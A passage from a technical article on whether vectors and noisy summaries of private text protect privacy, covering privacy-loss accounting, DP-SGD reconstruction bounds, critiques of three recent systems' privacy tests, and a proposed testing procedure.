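The stated ε is also hard to interpret. At ε = 10 the formula gives noise of length 77, but in Morris and colleagues' test, noise of length 2.8 was enough to make search with the same encoder useless. Yet Tsai and colleagues report that search on a collection of financial questions kept about two thirds of its quality at ε = 10, so their vectors were probably much longer, or their noise much weaker, than a direct reading of the formula suggests. Vector length matters because doubling the length of every vector doubles all the distances, and the same ε then allows the square of the original factor.

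### How privacy loss adds up

Fresh noise protects less with every release, because an attacker can average it out. After T releases of the same summary, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √T. To keep the original guarantee for the whole series, the curator must multiply the noise in each release by √T. Snedeker and colleagues' method does this for its T rounds of training.

Adding up the values of ε is valid but overstates the privacy loss from Gaussian noise. Suppose the chat service publishes its users' average vector every month, each time with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. Adding the values gives ε = 6 for a year. Rényi differential privacy is more precise because it measures how far apart the two output distributions are in a way that adds up exactly for Gaussian noise. Converting the total back gives ε of about 1.8 for the year, with the same δ. For daily releases, the same method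 gives about 11, which is a weak guarantee.

Shorter summaries allow more releases. Twelve monthly averages, each containing 64 numbers, contain 768 numbers in total. For the same total privacy guarantee, the noise added to each monthly average has the same magnitude as the noise added to a single release of 768 numbers.

An embedding database could lose its protection the same way if it added fresh noise each time someone retrieved a document's vector. An attacker who retrieved the vector 100 times could average the copies and reduce the noise from 0.01 to 0.001, a level at which Vec2Text scored 72.3. Adding the noise once and storing the result would prevent this.

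### Equal parameters, unequal protection

Two procedures with the same ε and δ can differ in how well they prevent reconstruction. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) demonstrated this for DP-SGD, the most common method of private training. At each step, DP-SGD includes each training record with probability q, clips the records' gradients, sums them and adds Gaussian noise. The total noise grows with the number of parameters being trained, so in one experiment Hayes and colleagues kept it small by training only the last layer of an existing image classifier.

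They assumed a very strong attacker who sees every noisy gradient, knows all the training records except one, and has narrowed that one down to ten equally likely candidates. Guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. If δ = 0, differential privacy limits the attacker's success rate to e^ε times the rate for guessing. At ε = 4 that limit is 546 per cent, so ε alone guarantees no protection here.

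Hayes and colleagues derived a useful limit directly from the noise level, the sampling rate q and the number of steps. It bounds how likely an event can become when the target's record is in the data, if the event's probability without that record is at most 10 per cent. They also built an attack that compares each candidate's gradient with the noisy gradients and picks the best match.

Both runs in the table had 100 steps, ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001, with the noise adjusted to give the same guarantee.

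| Share of records used per step | Proven limit on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 15% |
| 99% | 35% | 32% |

The attack's advantage over guessing was more than four times as large in the second run. This may be partly because, with 1 per cent sampling, a given record has a 37 per cent chance of never being used in 100 steps. The values of ε and δ describe how the output distributions with and without a record compare at only one point, and the distributions can differ elsewhere in ways that affect reconstruction.

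This matters because developers often accept a large ε to improve accuracy. In Hayes and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.9 per cent at ε = 1 and 89.1 per cent at ε = 10, compared with 93.9 per cent without privacy. A developer who only needs to prevent reconstruction could use the direct limit to judge whether the larger value is safe. An attack without a list of candidates began to work well on CIFAR-10 only when ε was between 1,000 and 10,000, but an attacker with good background knowledge needs far less information from the gradients.

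*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, published in October 2026, develops a related lower bound on reconstruction error. This bound also uses the sampling rates and noise levels directly, and it counts every training run on the protected data, so repeated runs add to the total. A developer can choose a level of protection and calculate how much noise training needs to achieve it.

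## How can a claim of privacy through compression be tested?

A good test measures how much better a capable attacker does with the summary than without it. Three systems published in 2025 and 2026 release vectors computed from private text, and their designers each tested privacy differently. None of these tests fully supports the designers' claims, but their gaps suggest how to design a better test.

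### A search query sent as 384 numbers

*As We May Search* describes a search tool that keeps a user's documents and models on a laptop. If the user needs outside information and consents, the tool turns the query into 384 numbers and sends only these to a remote index. The paper reports that, in a test on 285 legal and clinical queries, the vectors exposed none of the queries' words and none of their 708 sensitive entities, while search quality was 99.9 per cent of that for plain text. Masking the entities and sending the rest as text still exposed 86 per cent of the words and 61 per cent of the entities.

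The result for words is true by definition, because a list of numbers contains no words. An encoder that replaced each letter with a number would get the same perfect score. The result for entities should depend on an attack, but the paper does not describe one.

A real attacker would start from a strong position because the tool uses a public encoder, and the company running the remote index must use the same one for its documents for the search to work. That company could train an attack like the one by Morris and colleagues on public legal and medical text, or embed a list of likely queries and look for the closest match. The researchers acknowledge that their result is not a formal guarantee. They have not yet measured the risks from inversion by different kinds of attacker, leakage from a user's queries over time, or timing side channels, which reveal information through how long operations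 take or when they happen.

### A medical question sent as noisy averages

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents PPFT, a system for asking a company's language model a question without sending the text. The user's device computes a vector for each token, averages every four neighbouring vectors into one, adds noise with ε = 75 and sends the result. The company trains its model to answer from these noisy vectors. In the medical tests, each prompt listed an invented patient's age, sex, past conditions and symptoms, then asked for the likely diagnosis.

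The formal guarantee is far too weak to matter, so the case for privacy depends on the experiments. The guarantee weakens as the distance between two vectors grows. Two vectors of length 1 can be 2 apart, and at that distance the probability of an output can change by a factor of e^150, or about 10^65. This factor is for a single vector, and a prompt of 106 tokens produces 27.

In the main experiment, the attacker learned to rebuild prompts from noise-free vectors and then attacked noisy ones. It scored below 25 on Rouge-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100. An attacker trained on noisy vectors scored 44. Another, which started from a model that could already read the encoder's vectors, scored 39. Yoon and colleagues do not report a test that combined both advantages. Averaging 16 vectors at a time instead of four cut the noise-trained attacker's score to 18 but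 also lowered the system's accuracy on a legal task from 90 to 76 per cent.

These scores reveal little about privacy because the medical prompts all follow a template. One prompt, about a 27-year-old man, has 45 words if "27-year-old" counts as three. A guess containing only the template's fixed wording, with no age, sex or medical detail, matches 19 of them and scores

100 × (2 × 19)/(45 + 19) ≈ 59

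Someone could beat the strongest attacker's average score on this prompt without seeing a vector. Yoon and colleagues themselves warn that copying the template can inflate Rouge-L.

They also checked individual facts in the rebuilt prompts and found that the attack recovered 10 per cent of symptoms and about 1 per cent of ages and past conditions. But the company's own model chose the right diagnosis from the noisy vectors for 59 per cent of prompts in one medical collection and 70 per cent in another. The diagnosis is probably the most sensitive fact about the patient, and the system is designed to infer it. The company also receives the correct answers as text when it trains the model on private data. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that PPFT hides prompts but not answers. They did not test membership inference or linkage, and they reported only average scores.

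### A user embedding drawn at random

Ding and colleagues instead wanted to let phones upload text for a personalised service without revealing who sent it. Each phone learns a probability distribution for its user and attaches a new embedding, sampled from that distribution, to each upload. If the users' distributions overlap enough, several users could have produced any given embedding.

The test involved 1,435 people who had reviewed Kindle books. The attacker knew the centre of every user's distribution and assigned each of 1,000 embeddings to the nearest centre. The table shows the percentage of correct assignments for three language models at three noise levels (the standard deviation of each number in the embedding).

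| Language model | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 (default) | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 88.6 | 38.1 | 16.7 |
| T5 | 97.9 | 58.5 | 27.6 |
| Bart | 98.1 | 74.7 | 42.9 |

Random guessing would find the right user 0.07 per cent of the time, so at the default setting a single embedding made the attacker at least 500 times as likely to succeed. Ding and colleagues also plotted the GPT-2 embeddings in two dimensions, and the users look thoroughly mixed. The attacker still identified the user from the same embeddings 38 per cent of the time, so such a plot is poor evidence of anonymity.

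The test covers only one embedding at a time, but a phone sends many. Averaging four embeddings from the same user halves the noise, from 0.2 to 0.1. If the centres of the distributions are similar at both settings, the attacker would be right about 89 to 98 per cent of the time. The attacker must know that the four uploads came from the same user, which the text may reveal because the phone uploads it unaltered. Ding and colleagues did not test how well the text alone identifies its writer.

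They also propose a second version, which they support with a proof instead of an attribution test. It uses distributions that nobody can separate by looking only at the mixture of all users' embeddings. For example, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 could come from one user, or from two users, one favouring high values and the other low ones. This is another many-to-one argument, so it too depends on how little the attacker already knows about the users.

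### A test procedure

A test that avoids these gaps would follow six steps:

1. Give the attacker the encoder and a strong prior, including public data that resembles the private data.
2. Train the attack on summaries that have gone through the actual defence, with the same pooling, rounding and noise.
3. Test attribute inference, membership inference and linkage directly, as well as reconstruction.
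4. Give a second attacker the same prior and training data but no summary, and report the difference.
5. Report results for the worst-protected people alongside the average.
6. Repeat the attack with everything the system releases about one person over time.

Salemi (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, shows how to carry out the fourth step for linkage. A small model on the user's device edits a larger model's answers, so the company sees the edited answers but not the user's profile. The attacker tries to pick the user's profile from five, and would be right 20 per cent of the time by guessing. The attacker was right 22.5 per cent of the time with the question alone and 24 per cent with the edited answer as well, so the edits added 1.5 percentage points.

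The four wrong profiles were deliberately similar to the right one. With randomly chosen profiles, the attacker could find the right one almost every time from the question alone, which would have hidden any extra leakage from the answer. But the test had only 200 questions, so 1.5 points is a difference of three questions. The true increase could be zero or as much as about ten points.

Skipping these steps can reverse a conclusion. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested five defences meant to hide which images a developer had used to train a classifier. When they adapted the attack to each defence and measured leakage only for the most vulnerable images, they found about ten times as much leakage as the standard test had shown. DP-SGD, run with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless, still protected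 those images better than any of the five defences, at similar accuracy. A designer who offers a new defence without a proof should at least compare it with a baseline like this.

### Failed attacks and planted records

Suppose someone repeated the search-query test with a clearly described attack, and the attack recovered none of the 708 entities. If the entities were independent, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that this attack recovers less than 0.42 per cent of similar entities, because at any higher rate it would have at least a 95 per cent chance of recovering one or more of the 708. Entities in the same query are related, so the real limit would be somewhat higher.

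An attack that recovers little shows only what that one attacker could do, and a better attacker may recover far more. InstaHide, for example, looked secure until researchers found a way to undo its mixing. A successful attack is more conclusive because it proves the summary leaks at least as much as the attacker recovered.

It can be hard to tell whether an attacker learned a fact from the summary or guessed it from background knowledge. A tester can avoid this problem by planting records. For example, the tester could put a random four-digit PIN into each of 1,000 invented chat histories, have the chat service reduce each history to its 64 numbers, and ask the attacker for the PINs. Background knowledge doesn't help with random PINs, so each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If the attacker names 50 PINs correctly, the summaries must have revealed nearly all of those 50.

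For releases about many people, planted records can also put a lower limit on ε. The tester runs the release many times, with the planted record in half of the runs, and the attacker says each time whether it was there. Let TPR be the share of runs with the record in which the attacker correctly says yes, and FPR the share of runs without it in which the attacker wrongly says yes. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so

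ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Suppose the attacker says yes in 400 of 500 runs with the record and in 5 of 500 runs without it. With a negligible δ, the formula gives a lower limit on ε of ln(0.8/0.01), or about 4.4. Allowing for chance at 95 per cent confidence reduces this to about 3.5. A company that claimed ε = 1 for this release would almost certainly be wrong. If the attacker had done no better than guessing, the lower limit would be zero, but the true ε could still be large.

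The planted records should resemble those of the people most at risk, such as users with very unusual histories. Aerni and colleagues plant such records and measure leakage only on them, because searching a whole dataset for its most exposed member takes too much computation.

### One per cent of everyone, or everyone in one per cent

Suppose a service has 10,000 users, each with a record of 100 facts, and an attack recovers 1 per cent of the facts on average. It might recover one fact about every user, or all 100 facts about 100 users and nothing about the rest. These two cases have the same average but differ on other measures.

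| Measure | One fact about everyone | Everything about 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of a record recovered | 1% | 1% |
| Median share recovered | 1% | 0% |
| Average share for the worst-off 1% of users | 1% | 100% |
| Users whose whole record the attacker recovers | 0 | 100 |
| Users about whom the attacker learns something | 10,000 | 100 |

The first case is not necessarily safer. If the one fact is each user's HIV status, the attack has exposed something serious about everyone. A tester should therefore report results for each sensitive attribute as well as for each user.

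An average text-similarity score can hide the full recovery of some texts. *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services*, by Ye, Luo and colleagues, treats a prompt as protected if the attacker's reconstruction scores below 50 on Rouge-L and meets similar limits on two related measures. With their defence, the average Rouge-L scores for five language models were between 39 and 49. An average of 49 could mean that the attacker recovered about half of each text, or rebuilt 49 per cent of the texts perfectly and got nothing from the others. Even a text below the limit may reveal a name or an address. Counting exact matches and recovered names would show more of this leakage.

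In membership tests, researchers often report how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging only one outsider in 1,000. This measure is more informative than average accuracy, but it can still miss a complete loss of privacy for one person. Aerni and colleagues give the example of a procedure that outputs 1 if the record of one particular person, say Ann, is in the data and 0 otherwise. In a test on 50,000 people, the share of members that an attack finds can exceed the share of outsiders it wrongly flags by at most 1/50,000, so the procedure looks almost perfectly private. Repeating the release with and without Ann's record, and measuring the attack on her alone, shows that the attack is right every time.

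### Wording the claim

Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4 per cent of short health prompts from one commercial encoder. They write that their results describe one attack configuration on selected datasets and do not show which encoder is safest against other attacks. They also note that they trained each attack only once and calculated no confidence intervals. Stating such limits is even more important when an attack fails, because readers may take the failure as proof of safety.

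The table gives the strongest plain claim that each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|
| The system sends vectors instead of text | We do not send your words. |
| A specific attack failed | This attack, with this access, did at most x points better than guessing on these data. |
| An attack found planted secrets | The summary leaks at least this much. |
| A counting bound | Nobody can reliably rebuild a whole input as unpredictable as these. |
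| A theorem about average error | Nobody can rebuild inputs from this population more accurately than this on average. |
| Differential privacy, totalled over all releases | Whatever an attacker knows, your data changes the chance of any outcome by at most this factor, plus a small δ. |

The search tool's designers could accurately say that they send numbers instead of words and haven't measured what the recipient can infer from the numbers. PPFT's designers could say that the company doesn't receive the prompt as text but can often work out the diagnosis. Ding and colleagues could say that, at the default setting, one embedding was enough to identify the right user out of 1,435 in 38 to 75 per cent of tests. None of this evidence justifies calling the vectors "anonymous" or "irreversible".

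### When a summary still needs a lock

A summary that a service uses to make predictions about a person will reveal something about that person, so the service needs to control who can use it. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls for stored embeddings. Salemi also warns that a company holding a user's profile, even in disguised form, can keep asking its model questions about the user without the user taking part, as long as the profile is still useful for personalisation.

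An organisation can also make attacks harder by limiting queries to a private encoder and storing the original texts separately from their vectors. Raelijohn and colleagues compared published reconstruction attacks and found that all of them needed either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. These measures aren't enough by themselves, because the vec2vec attack revealed some topics and diseases without either.

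Ordinary encryption protects stored vectors from a thief who doesn't have the key, but not from the company, which has to decrypt them before using them. Homomorphic encryption would protect them from the company too, because it lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. However, Salemi reports that it can make a large language model more than 1,000 times slower, and that no major provider offers it.

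Kurilenko proposed a compromise for search in June 2026. The owner shortens the stored vectors, rotates them with a secret matrix, and uses homomorphic encryption only for the query when re-ranking the results. The rotation is much weaker than encryption because it leaves the distances between the shortened vectors unchanged. As with a secret projection, anyone with enough pairs of original and rotated vectors could also recover the matrix.

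Salemi concludes that only a model running entirely on the user's device is suitable for data such as banking credentials, where even a small leak is unacceptable. Such a model may give worse answers, but the company never receives a summary it could misuse or lose.
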